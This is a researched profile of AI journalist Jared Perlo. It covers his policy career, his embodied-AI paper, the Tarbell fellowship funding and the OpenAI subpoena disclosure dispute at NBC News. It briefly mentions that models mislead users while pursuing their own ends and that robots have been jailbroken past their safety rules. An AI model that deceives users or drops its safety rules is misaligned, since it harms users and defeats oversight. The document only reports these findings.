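# Jared Perlo's career path to AI reporting at NBC News

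## Education and policy work before journalism

Jared Perlo covers artificial intelligence for NBC News, which he joined through a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that trains journalists and pays for their placements in newsrooms. Before that he worked in public policy, first on health, then on poverty and employment, and finally on AI. Most of the evidence for those years comes from short biographies on university and employer websites. Few of them give dates, so some of the years in this account are probable rather than certain.

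### Three degrees and a start in public health

J-PAL's staff page *Jared Perlo* lists an AB (Harvard's name for a bachelor's degree) in History and Science, a Cambridge MPhil in History and Philosophy of Science and Medicine, and a master's in economics from the Barcelona School of Economics. Perlo later returned to Dunster House, his old Harvard residence, as a tutor. In his welcome note to students there, *Jared Perlo*, he writes that he graduated from Harvard in 2019 and finished his Barcelona degree, which focused on development and health economics, in July 2022. The Cambridge degree came between the two. Harvard Magazine's *Cambridge Scholars* (2019) lists him among four seniors with scholarships to Cambridge for the 2019–2020 academic year.

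Much of this study concerned health. Harvard's biography of Perlo for the scholarship, *Jared Perlo*, also lists a secondary field in global health and health policy, and student research on homelessness in Paris, African-American views of eugenics at Tuskegee University in Alabama, and HIV/AIDS treatment in Chennai. Perlo presented the Chennai results at the 2018 International AIDS Conference, so the HIV/AIDS research in India that J-PAL mentions among his earlier work is almost certainly an undergraduate project completed by July 2018.

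Perlo held two jobs before J-PAL. He returned to Boston in the first year of the pandemic to work on distributing COVID vaccines. The first American vaccinations outside trials took place in December 2020, so he probably did most of that work that winter and the following spring. He also served on the Community, Rights and Gender team of The Global Fund, which pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. None of the biographies gives dates for that post.

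### J-PAL and the testing of policies

In 2022 Perlo joined the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), a research centre at MIT that tests anti-poverty policies with randomised evaluations, in which chance decides who gets a programme. When people choose whether to take a job-training course, those who sign up may be keener or better connected than those who do not, so comparing their later wages does not isolate the effect of the course. With random assignment and enough participants, the two groups are similar on average, even in traits that nobody measured. If their outcomes later differ by more than luck would produce, the programme is the likely cause.

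A trial from the conference where Perlo presented shows how this works in practice, although it was not a J-PAL study. Health officials in Swaziland (now Eswatini) wanted to know what would happen if clinics offered HIV drugs to everyone who tested positive, without waiting for the disease to advance. They used a "stepped-wedge" design, in which every site eventually adopts the new policy, in random order, and the sites still waiting serve as the comparison. According to the International AIDS Society's *22nd International AIDS Conference* (2018), 79% of patients under the new policy reached viral suppression (very low levels of the virus), against 4% under the old one. Patients under the new policy were also 60% more likely to stay in care. The gap in viral suppression is so wide partly because the old policy left many patients without drugs for a time, so it reflects the effect of changing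 who gets treatment and is weak evidence of how well the drugs themselves work.

J-PAL also tries to get governments to act on such results. MIT ILP's *Jared Perlo* lists Claire Walsh beside him as a senior policy manager. She was leading that effort when the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed her. In the interview, *Claire Walsh on testing which policies work*, Rob Wiblin called J-PAL's researchers pioneers of experiments on what helps people in poverty. More recently, changes to brick-making in Bangladesh cut coal use and pollution while raising profits, and J-PAL (2025) published a case study of how that finding moved into policy.

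Policy associates do much of this work of bringing evidence from researchers to officials. Perlo belonged to J-PAL Global and worked on its health and labour-market sectors. No public description of his daily tasks has been found, but profiles of staff in the North America office give an idea of the role. One policy associate, Maria Arzumanov, helped state and local leaders use evidence on social problems, according to J-PAL. A colleague told J-PAL about helping to run a course on impact evaluation and teaching a small group of its participants. The job involves reading studies closely and explaining them to others, skills that are also useful in a newsroom, though Perlo has not drawn that connection in any of these biographies.

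### The turn to AI

The Dunster House note already lists AI last among his interests, after history, jazz and philosophy. The J-PAL staff page mentions only health and labour markets. A later biography, *Jared Perlo*, from Tech Policy Press, an online publication about technology and democracy, adds technology policy to his J-PAL subjects, so his move towards AI may have begun there. It also lists two new posts, Winter Fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and senior policy analyst at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA).

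The two organisations work in neighbouring fields. AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or the pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. AI governance concerns the laws, standards, company rules and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. For example, a safety researcher might try to make a model refuse dangerous requests, while a governance researcher might ask whether a regulator should test the model before its release, often with the same harms in mind.

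GovAI is a research non-profit that runs three-month fellowships in summer and winter. GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* describes them as open both to people early in their careers and to established professionals new to the field. Fellows choose their own topic. They spend two weeks surveying the field, settle on a proposal with a supervisor, and then work towards a report, journal article, op-ed or similar work, according to GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2026*.

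CeSIA, a Paris organisation, has a more openly persuasive purpose. In a post shortly before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, it said it was founded in March 2024 and had eight employees. It taught university courses on AI safety, took part in drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and advised French YouTubers, one of whose videos got more than three million views. Its technical staff built BELLS, a benchmark that tests the filters companies use to catch dangerous requests to language models. Every filter they tried did badly on at least one set of attacks. CeSIA puts so much effort into policy and public outreach because it believes that technical work will not be enough and that many policymakers and most of the population are unaware of potentially catastrophic risks. Its philanthropic funders included Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing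 Fund. Perlo therefore worked for an organisation with a declared position on AI risk, but there is no record of what he did there beyond one research paper.

Tech Policy Press does not date either position, but Perlo held both at once, and CeSIA did not exist before March 2024. The research paper, which thanks both organisations, appeared in September 2025. GovAI's winter 2025 fellowship fits these dates best, and it is fairly safe to infer that Perlo was in that cohort. Opportunities for Youth's *Winter Fellowship 2025* (2024), a repost of GovAI's call for applicants, advertised a stay in Oxford from January to April 2025 with a stipend of £9,000. It is not known when Perlo left J-PAL or how long he stayed at CeSIA.

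### The paper on embodied AI

Perlo's main work from this period is a paper on robots, *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025). It covers systems that perceive and act in the physical world, such as delivery drones, security robots and machines that help care for the elderly. Its argument starts from the shift from older industrial robots, which repeat set movements in a controlled space, to newer ones that can run on vision-language-action models. These models take in camera images and a spoken or written instruction and produce motor commands much as a chatbot produces words. A robot built this way can attempt tasks that nobody programmed step by step, but it also inherits the faults of its language model. *Embodied AI* acknowledges that "embodied AI" is partly a marketing term for what engineers have long called robotics.

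They sort the risks into four classes:

- **Physical.** Someone may use a robot to hurt people, or it may hurt them by accident. Researchers have already "jailbroken" commercially available robots, which means phrasing requests so that the language model drops its safety rules. Accidents can follow from the "reality gap", the difference between the simulation in which a robot trained and the place where it works.
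- **Informational.** A robot that moves around a home can collect far more than a fixed camera, and it can repeat a language model's false statements to people who trust it.
- **Economic.** Robots may displace physical labour, widen inequality and concentrate power in the hands of their owners.
- **Social.** This class takes in discrimination, unclear responsibility for harm, lack of trust, emotional attachment to machines and wider changes in how people live and work.

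The evidence for these classes of risk is uneven. Researchers have jailbroken real robots in experiments, and Perlo and his co-authors cite reports that workplace injuries increased after AI-controlled machines were introduced. Other risks are hypothetical for now, such as a robot swarm that runs people over while freeing itself from a jam, or a coup carried out with the help of robots. Perlo and his co-authors say they include existing, emerging and projected risks, but they do not rank them by likelihood, so the list is more useful for identifying risks a regulator might consider than for deciding which to address first. They also acknowledge that the classes overlap, since concentrated power is both a social and an economic problem.

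The legal review covers the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. Because few laws deal specifically with embodied AI, Perlo and his colleagues look at rules for the most similar technologies: conventional robots, self-driving vehicles and software agents. One model is Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which makes an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer, legally responsible for the vehicle while it drives itself. German law treats the human as the driver at the level of automation where the car can ask a person to take over, and holds the vehicle's "keeper" strictly liable at the next level up. Perlo and his colleagues doubt that the German approach would work well for other robots, because it holds a single keeper liable when the manufacturer, software supplier, operator and owner may all have contributed to an accident.

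The nearest thing to a comprehensive law on robots is the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which requires safety testing and confines a machine to its defined task and space. That suits a factory arm, but a household robot sold on its ability to go anywhere and do most things is harder to certify. The authors think it unrealistic to expect laboratories that now test materials and locking mechanisms to do it. They find a similar mismatch in the GDPR, the European data-protection law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated processing, with recourse to a human. Nobody has worked out how a person would use that right during a physical confrontation with an autonomous machine.

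The Machinery Regulation requires companies to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, and the EU's AI Act requires at least six months for high-risk systems. A manufacturer can satisfy both by keeping the data for a year, so the guidance seems less contradictory than Perlo and colleagues suggest. Their introduction also describes an "alarming policy vacuum", which is in some tension with their finding that existing rules already address many of the risks. The summary table breaks the four classes into twelve risks and records a serious lack of rules in all three neighbouring fields for five of them: labour displacement, inequality, concentration of power, human attachment to robots, and transformative effects on society. These gaps are largely economic and social, and lawmakers already have a good deal to build on for physical safety and privacy.

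The authors make five recommendations:

1. Governments and researchers should invest in safety research, above all in tests of how robots behave in unfamiliar situations.
2. National bodies should require certification before deployment. Each system would carry a "model card" stating how it was trained and where it may operate, with stricter tests for an autonomous limousine than for a toy.
3. Industry should write standards faster than legislatures can, including one for "black boxes" that record a robot's sensor data before an accident. The authors note that such recorders would create a privacy risk of their own.
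4. Lawmakers should settle who is liable when no human is in control.
5. Governments should prepare for job losses and social change, for instance by deciding in advance who would qualify for assistance and whether some areas of life should be closed to robots.

The fifth is the least developed. Perlo and colleagues call current proposals for a universal basic income or guaranteed access to computing power sparse and abstract. They usefully point out that the economic harm may come from machines that work too well, while most safety rules respond to machines that fail. Labour markets had been one of Perlo's subjects at J-PAL, though the paper does not show which author wrote which part.

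Perlo and colleagues accept that these problems overlap heavily with those of language models, but they argue that a safer model would not settle whether a robot's hardware suits its software, who monitors the robot once it is in use, or what happens to the people whose work it takes over. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson also think the physical side needs separate attention. They call for a dedicated effort across disciplines and point to a new Physical AI Safety Institute. A stronger reason for caution about the paper is that it leaves out China, which Perlo and his co-authors expected to produce some of the most comprehensive rules anywhere. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) cites a Chinese standard system for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence, released in Beijing on 28 February 2026, within months of the paper. Shaoshan Liu, who directs embodied-AI research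 at an institute in Shenzhen, is one of the people Perlo and his co-authors thank for their input.

A second version appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, in a track for position papers, which argue for a view and need not report new experiments. It lists four authors, down from five, and its new title, *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* (2025), calls for action where the earlier one only named the subject. Perlo co-wrote the paper as a policy researcher, for readers who expected recommendations, so it is not evidence of what he thinks about other AI stories or how he would report them.

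### No sign of an earlier reporting job

None of the biographies mentions work as a reporter. The Harvard biography is detailed enough to include the trombone, ham radio and a job teaching celestial navigation, but it doesn't mention a student newspaper. The biographies may have left out a few freelance articles, but they probably would not all have omitted a staff job in a newsroom. The closest thing to journalism in these years is Perlo's page on Tech Policy Press. The page is among those for the site's contributors, which suggests that Perlo wrote at least one piece for the site, but no such article has been found.

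## The Tarbell fellowship and the move to NBC News

Perlo would not have needed newsroom experience to join the Tarbell fellowship. For its 2025 cohort, the Tarbell Center favoured applicants with experience in AI governance, technical research or journalism, but required none of these. It kept the same rule a year later in the advertisement *Tarbell Fellow*, which invited "journalists and would-be journalists" to apply. Perlo's work at GovAI and CeSIA would have counted as experience in AI governance. He could therefore plausibly have moved from policy work to NBC News through the fellowship, but the evidence that he did is indirect.

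### How the fellowship works

The programme lasts a year, and applications for the 2025 cohort closed on 28 February 2025. The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* sets out the selection steps for the 2027–28 round, and the 2025 process was probably similar. Applicants take a work test and then interview with Tarbell. Newsrooms hold their own interviews before the final selection in late March, so an editor can presumably turn down a candidate Tarbell likes.

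The 2025 fellows began in June with a ten-week course on AI and the basics of journalism. The course is now remote and full-time, with guest lectures and graded assignments. The fellows then attended a week-long summit in San Francisco and began their placements in September. A fellow with no reporting experience would have had less than three months of preparation and would have learned much of the job from the host newsroom's editors.

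The placement ran for nine months, from September 2025 to May 2026. Fellows spend it reporting on AI for their host newsroom. Tani (2025) reports in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, an article for the news site Semafor, that The Verge's newsroom largely treats its fellows like junior employees. Tarbell was open to funding extensions of up to 24 months if both sides were interested.

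In a September 2025 fundraising appeal, the Tarbell Center reported that 42% of its full-time alumni had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. Others were freelancing, had left journalism, or had accepted Tarbell-funded 12-month extensions. The 42% is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of these people would have found such jobs without the fellowship. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reported that the programme more than doubled in size, from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

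### Who pays the fellow

Tarbell pays the fellow, while the host newsroom assigns and edits the work. For the 2025 cohort, Tarbell advertised a stipend of up to $50,000 for the nine-month placement. The September 2025 appeal lists a maximum of $70,000 for the twelve-month programme. The difference in length may explain most of the gap, since $50,000 over nine months equals about $67,000 over twelve.

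Pay has risen since then. *Tarbell Fellow* (2025), the Tarbell Center's advertisement for the 2026–27 cohort on another job board, offered $60,000 to $80,000 to people early in their careers and $90,000 to $110,000 to those with more than five years of relevant experience. Experience in AI or journalism counted towards the five years, so a policy analyst could qualify for the higher band without having worked as a reporter. For 2027–28, the Tarbell Center offers ordinary fellows $75,000 to $120,000, depending on experience and the cost of living, and senior fellows up to $135,000.

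The fellowship appeals to newsrooms because they get a full-time reporter on a major subject without paying the salary. Tarbell justifies the arrangement by saying that newsrooms are short of money and staff. In the fundraising appeal, the Tarbell Center argued that even technology desks that follow AI closely tend to cover new models and funding deals, and give too little attention to lobbying, technical research and Chinese policy.

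Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reviewed Tarbell for potential donors in November 2025, and Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* reproduces the review. He liked the programme but doubted whether people entering the field needed fellowships, since there was more technology reporting every day. His doubt is compatible with the case for funding, because more AI news can still leave slow or expensive investigations undone.

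### Tarbell's funders and effective altruism

Most of Tarbell's money comes from one foundation. Manifund, a funding platform that compiles grants from public sources, counts about $26.0 million in grants to Tarbell from 2022 to 2026. Of that, $23.1 million, or 89%, came from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the source of its fortune. The other large donors on the list are:

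- Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gave $2.11 million, at least some of it through the Survival and Flourishing Fund;
- the EA Infrastructure Fund, which gave $593,334;
- the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that warns about the risks of AI, which gave $150,000.

The total overstates what Tarbell had to spend on the 2025 cohort because it includes money that arrived after the placements began, such as $807,000 from Tallinn in September 2026. Sixteen stipends at $50,000 each would have cost $800,000, a modest expense compared with the total.

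*Tarbell* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's notice of its $150,000 grant, assigns the money to Tarbell Grants, which pays established journalists to report on current and future harms from AI and is separate from the fellowship. The grant may still have helped the fellowship indirectly by freeing up Tarbell's other money.

The Washington Examiner links Tarbell's main funders to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with their time and money. They often compare causes by asking how many people a problem affects, how much attention it already gets and how much additional work would achieve. This led many to support health and poverty programmes backed by strong evidence, including randomised trials like J-PAL's. Others concluded that AI deserved priority. They reason that if there is even a small chance that advanced AI could kill or disempower most of humanity,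 and few people are working to prevent it, more work could be unusually valuable.

The weak point of this argument is that its conclusion depends heavily on the assumed chance of an unprecedented catastrophe. A trial can measure how well a malaria programme works, but there is no comparable way to measure that chance. Tani notes that some investors and technologists dismiss part of the worry as science fiction. Coefficient Giving told Tani that AI could greatly help science and economic growth but might also pose unprecedented risks, and called this a common-sense view.

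The Survival and Flourishing Fund also supported CeSIA, so Perlo's policy work and the Tarbell fellowship shared a funder. This is unsurprising in a field with few large donors and is not evidence of Perlo's own beliefs. None of the biographies or news reports describes him as an effective altruist.

### What the editorial firewall covers

An editorial firewall is a rule that funders have no say in what journalists report or how they report it. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told Semafor that Tarbell has two. One separates donors from Tarbell's work, and the other separates Tarbell from the newsrooms it funds. Describing the second, Crosson told Tani, "Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments, or angles."

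People familiar with the placements at NBC News, Bloomberg and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, also told Tani that the fellows answer to editors at those organisations. They would not discuss the arrangements on the record, and they and Crosson all have an interest in the firewall's reputation. But neither Tani nor the Washington Examiner, whose article is hostile to the programme, reports a case in which Tarbell or a donor changed a story. Hosts can also end an agreement, as Semafor did several weeks into a 2025 placement, without having published any of the fellow's work.

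The firewall applies once a fellow is in a newsroom, but Tarbell has more influence earlier, when it chooses and trains fellows. Tarbell says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", the Washington Examiner reported. Yet when Tarbell recruited for the 2025 cohort, it described its ideal applicants as people who wanted a career in journalism and were concerned about the potential risks of advanced AI. It also described journalism as a career neglected by people who want to reduce those risks. Concern about AI risk does not commit a reporter to any particular policy, but it is a disputed position, and Tarbell was looking for people who already held it.

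Tarbell's fundraising appeal has a similar slant. The Tarbell Center blames poor coverage partly on journalists' scepticism that AI could transform society within 20 years or threaten it on a large scale. It attributes this scepticism mainly to unfamiliarity with the evidence, and barely allows for the possibility that a reporter could study the evidence and remain unconvinced.

The fellows may still report fairly. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said in a comment reproduced by Manifund that Tarbell journalists had read the research before they called, asked critical questions and made fewer factual errors than most reporters. Hobbhahn is not a neutral source, because he works in the field that Tarbell's donors support and recommended a $10,000 donation in the same comment. Tani thinks editors should hesitate before accepting such fellows, but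 credits them with newsworthy scoops, some favourable to AI and some critical of both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. There is better evidence that Tarbell influences which subjects get a reporter than that it influences what the stories conclude.

Disclosure lets readers judge this for themselves. Abu-Fadel reports that Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support. According to its profile on the donation site Every.org, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, it does not accept anonymous gifts above that amount. Asking newsrooms to disclose the support is a weaker safeguard than making disclosure a condition of funding, because an article's readers depend on the newsroom to mention the connection.

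The second firewall will matter more as Tarbell starts to fund newsrooms directly. In October 2026 it pledged $10 million for AI journalism by the end of 2027, beginning with $480,000 for an NPR video podcast and $250,000 for an NPR desk that covers power and influence, according to Abu-Fadel. An editor whose desk relies on a grant of that size has more reason to please Tarbell than one who would lose only a fellow.

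### When Perlo joined NBC News

When Tarbell advertised the 2025 fellowship, it named a dozen hosts, ranging from the Los Angeles Times and Time to specialist publications such as Lawfare and ChinaTalk. NBC News was not among them and probably signed up later. The Washington Examiner reports that NBC took on its Tarbell fellow a month before announcing major layoffs in October 2025, which points to September, when the cohort's placements began. Tarbell's advertisement for the next cohort, *Tarbell Fellow*, also lists NBC News among the previous year's placements.

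If Perlo was that fellow, he joined NBC News in September 2025. That date fits the rest of his career, since GovAI's winter fellowship, which he probably held, ended in April 2025 and Tarbell's course began in June. He is unlikely to have started at NBC in 2024 if he spent the following winter in Oxford.

That Perlo was NBC's Tarbell fellow is an inference. Neither the Washington Examiner nor Tani names the fellow, and the six fellows whom the Tarbell Center gives as examples in its appeal all worked elsewhere. The fellowship is the most likely explanation for his hiring because the dates, subject and background match, but NBC could have hired him by another route. Documenting the link would require a list of fellows, an announcement or a note beside one of his articles.

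### Perlo's beat

Little firm evidence shows which areas of AI Perlo focuses on at NBC News. Tani and the Washington Examiner both attribute one NBC story, *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), to the organisation's Tarbell fellow. The story later drew a complaint from OpenAI about the author's funding.

The story reported that at least seven non-profits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) as part of the company's court battle with Elon Musk. OpenAI suggested that the groups had some connection to Musk. The groups called the demands overly broad and said they appeared to be intimidation. The San Francisco Foundation, a critic quoted in the story, reposted the story's opening paragraphs without a byline, so the excerpt does not show who wrote the story.

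If Perlo wrote the story, he had moved from recommending rules for AI to investigating how an AI company treats its critics. This would have required considerably different methods, because a policy paper can rely largely on published laws and research, while a story like this depends on people willing to talk about a legal dispute. One article would still be too little to define a beat.

Perlo's current job title is also undocumented. A standard placement would have ended in May 2026, so if he came as a fellow and stayed on, he either received an extension or took a job with NBC. The difference matters for disclosure because Tarbell might still be funding his work under an extension.

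## OpenAI's complaint about an NBC News story and its funding

On 15 October 2025, NBC News published a story in which non-profits accused OpenAI of using legal demands to silence them. OpenAI then complained to NBC about who had paid the reporter. The episode is better evidence of a lapse in disclosure than of slanted reporting, though Tarbell's critics see the story as an example of donors shaping coverage of AI.

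The news reports on the episode do not name the reporter. Perlo fits the description, but it is safest to call the author "NBC's Tarbell fellow".

### The subpoenas and the Musk lawsuit

In American federal courts, a lawyer for a party to a lawsuit can subpoena people outside the case without first asking a judge. The recipient can comply, negotiate a narrower request or object. If the recipient objects, the sender has to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. An excessive subpoena may therefore produce nothing, but a small organisation still has to pay lawyers to resist it.

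OpenAI's subpoenas arose from its legal dispute with Elon Musk, who co-founded it as a non-profit in 2015 and left its board in 2018. Musk sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI had broken its founding agreement by putting profit first, and later asked the court to block its conversion into a for-profit company. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims accusing Musk of harassment, including a sham bid to buy the company. The counterclaims gave OpenAI a legitimate reason to ask whether Musk was funding or directing its critics.

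Many of those critics had their own reasons to oppose the conversion. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told NBC News that her organisation objected because OpenAI had built up its assets for a charitable purpose.

The San Francisco Standard reported on the subpoenas weeks before NBC, though Tani credits NBC with breaking the story. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*, the Standard found that Encode, a small AI policy non-profit, and at least two similar groups had received them. On a call with non-profits that opposed the restructuring, an OpenAI representative suggested that competitors were funding the groups. OpenAI had also sent a request to Jeffrey Gardner, a test-preparation teacher in New York whose home belonged to a company called Tesla Place, LLC. Gardner said the name came from a street where he used to live.

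Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, gave a fuller account on X on 10 October. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) reports that Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate critics. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI had served two subpoenas in early August, one on Encode and one on Calvin personally. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's to his home at dinner time. California was then debating SB 53, a bill on transparency and whistleblower protection at large AI companies. Encode supported the bill, and the governor later signed it. NBC's story appeared five days after Calvin's account and reported that at least seven non-profits had received subpoenas.

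### OpenAI's public defence

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded publicly to Calvin. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces Kwon's posts, the text of the requests and many of the replies. Mowshowitz is openly hostile to OpenAI, but readers can use the documents to judge the dispute for themselves.

Kwon mainly argued that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk without fully disclosing its funding, so OpenAI was entitled to ask whether a competitor was behind it. He described subpoenas as a routine way to gather facts. OpenAI also said the subpoenas were meant to preserve evidence in the Musk case and did not start a new lawsuit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

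Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI, disputed this. Encode had filed an amicus brief, which lets an outsider present an argument to the court without joining the case. Page said that non-profits often file such briefs and are very rarely subpoenaed for it, and that Encode's brief included information about its funding. He also named three other subpoena recipients, LASST, the Midas Project and Eko, that had filed no such brief. All four groups had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. Page was not neutral, having worked with several of them on an open letter, but he accepted that OpenAI could seek information about Musk from third parties if its requests were narrow and well founded.

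OpenAI's requests to Encode were broad. Kwon published all nine, apparently expecting them to help his case. Some concern Musk, such as those about any role he had in founding Encode or any donation he made to it. But OpenAI also asked for the name of every Encode funder, with amounts and dates, for all documents about OpenAI's own governance, and for everything about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI". Kwon replied that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. That may explain the wording, but OpenAI could have asked only about Musk's involvement in the bill, which was one item in the much larger category it requested.

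The Midas Project received similar demands. Kwon said the group had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said he would gladly have answered a question about Musk's money, but that OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

The critics included Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that OpenAI should not become a frightening power. The journalist Timothy Lee offered a less sinister explanation, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That is plausible, but Kwon defended what the lawyers had done.

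OpenAI seems to have stopped pursuing its subpoena of Encode. Calvin says Encode objected and never heard back, while Kwon says Encode's lawyers denied having some of the material and refused to answer other requests before the evidence-gathering stage closed. In May 2026 a jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, but the verdict did not resolve the dispute over the subpoenas. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that the subpoenas still worried other charities after OpenAI completed its restructuring.

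### The private complaint to NBC

The complaint became public on 7 December 2025, when Tani reported it. OpenAI had told NBC privately that Tarbell paid the story's author and received some of its money from the Future of Life Institute, which the story mentioned. NBC then added a disclosure. Tani does not say who described the complaint to him or when OpenAI made it. OpenAI declined to comment to him on the complaint or the fellowship.

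The institute had a stake in the story. The Washington Examiner includes it among the opponents OpenAI was accused of trying to silence. In a request that also covered Musk and Meta, OpenAI had asked Encode for any communications with the institute about the company or the lawsuit. The institute's $150,000 grant was for a different Tarbell programme and probably paid none of the fellow's stipend. Even so, a reader would reasonably want to know that an organisation in the story had given money to the group that paid the reporter.

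OpenAI was asking NBC who was paying, much as it had asked Encode. It suspected that Encode had a link to Musk, which Encode denied, and Kwon offered no evidence for it beyond the brief. In NBC's case the link existed. One media executive whose outlet had worked with Tarbell told Tani that OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward". That is a fair criticism of some of the subpoenas, but it doesn't address the point of the complaint to NBC.

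Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, made a related mistake when he told Tani it was revealing that OpenAI had tried to discredit the reporting without addressing its findings. The complaint, as Tani describes it, was about disclosure, so it could be justified even if every fact in the story was correct.

### How well the story holds up

The story's central facts are sound. Kwon confirmed that OpenAI had sent subpoenas and published the requests sent to two recipients, and Page named four recipients in all. NBC's total of at least seven relies more on its own reporting, but Tani gives no sign that OpenAI disputed it. The published requests support the non-profits' complaint that the demands were too broad.

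OpenAI's motive is harder to establish. The breadth of the requests, their timing during the debate over SB 53 and the choice of recipients fit both an attempt to intimidate critics and a badly supervised search for Musk's allies. NBC attributed the charge of intimidation to the non-profits and reported OpenAI's suggestion that they had links to Musk, which was a reasonable way to handle a claim it could not prove.

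### The late disclosure

NBC did less well on disclosure. It knew that Tarbell was paying its reporter, and Tarbell publicly lists the Future of Life Institute as a donor of between $100,000 and $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner. If the institute was already on the list in October, an editor could have found the connection in a few minutes. It is not clear whether anyone at NBC checked or whether the fellow mentioned the connection.

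The Washington Examiner writes only that NBC "included" a disclosure, which makes it sound as if the note was there from the start. Its article came out before Tani's, so NBC must have added the note within about seven weeks of publishing the story. People who read the story before NBC added it weren't told of the connection. They may have been the majority, since news stories usually get most of their readers in the first few days.

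This kind of mistake is easy to prevent. A newsroom can put a standing note under every article by a funded reporter and check the funder's donors whenever a story names an organisation with an interest in the subject. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) describes a new fund for grants to newsrooms, which will make these precautions more necessary. Abu-Fadel identifies NPR's Tarbell-funded podcast as *Machine Gods*, and NPR will have the same problem as NBC whenever the podcast covers one of Tarbell's donors.

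### The case against funder-paid reporters

Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it, and some of Tarbell's critics object to the whole arrangement. These critics, many of them accelerationists who want AI developed quickly and with few restrictions, told Tani that newsrooms were in effect accepting free labour and favouring one side of an ideological dispute. The Washington Examiner makes a similar case, and points out that Dustin Moskovitz, the source of most of Tarbell's money, signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

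The free-labour argument is more persuasive because it does not depend on anyone interfering with a story. NBC took on its fellow shortly before laying off staff. A newsroom in that position may add an AI reporter while cutting other subjects because somebody else is paying for the reporter. The donors would then have changed the balance of its coverage.

Tarbell's defenders reply that the host's editors decide what fellows write and that a firewall keeps donors away from the work. Naina Bajekal, the communications director of Coefficient Giving, Tarbell's largest donor, told Tani that Coefficient Giving was not involved in coverage decisions. Bajekal was previously executive editor of Time, which has hosted four Tarbell fellows. This shows how closely connected the people in this dispute are, though it is not evidence of impropriety. Tani also asked an expert on media ethics in non-profits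 for an opinion, but the expert declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

Tani is hesitant about such fellows partly because trust in the media is so low, but he notes that the news business has already loosened other boundaries. Many publishers take a cut when readers buy products they recommend, and podcast hosts read advertisements because listeners trust them. These practices make Tarbell's arrangement less unusual but hardly justify it.

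### The Examiner's review of fellows' stories

The main evidence that Tarbell's money affects coverage comes from the Washington Examiner, which reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. Other stories covered chatbots and self-harm, data security, deepfakes, cheating, biased models, the energy use of data centres, and models that mislead users while pursuing their own ends. The Examiner notes that many of these angles are popular with AI safety advocates in the effective altruism movement.

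The Examiner's review does not show how often other AI reporters wrote about the same subjects. Most of them probably wrote a good deal about safety and regulation in late 2025, when California passed a major AI law. The Examiner also does not give percentages or say how many articles it read or how it sorted them, so nobody can check the result or make the comparison.

A better test would compare AI stories by fellows with those by colleagues on ordinary salaries, drawn from the same newsrooms over the same months. People who could not see the bylines would sort the stories by subject and tone. If the fellows' stories were more negative, that would be informative, but it would not isolate the effect of the money. People who already worry about AI risk may be more likely to apply to Tarbell, and they might write similar stories whoever paid them. J-PAL uses random assignment to avoid this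 sort of problem, but newsrooms do not choose reporters at random. The best available substitute would be to compare each newsroom's coverage before and after a fellow arrived, alongside coverage from similar newsrooms that had no fellows.

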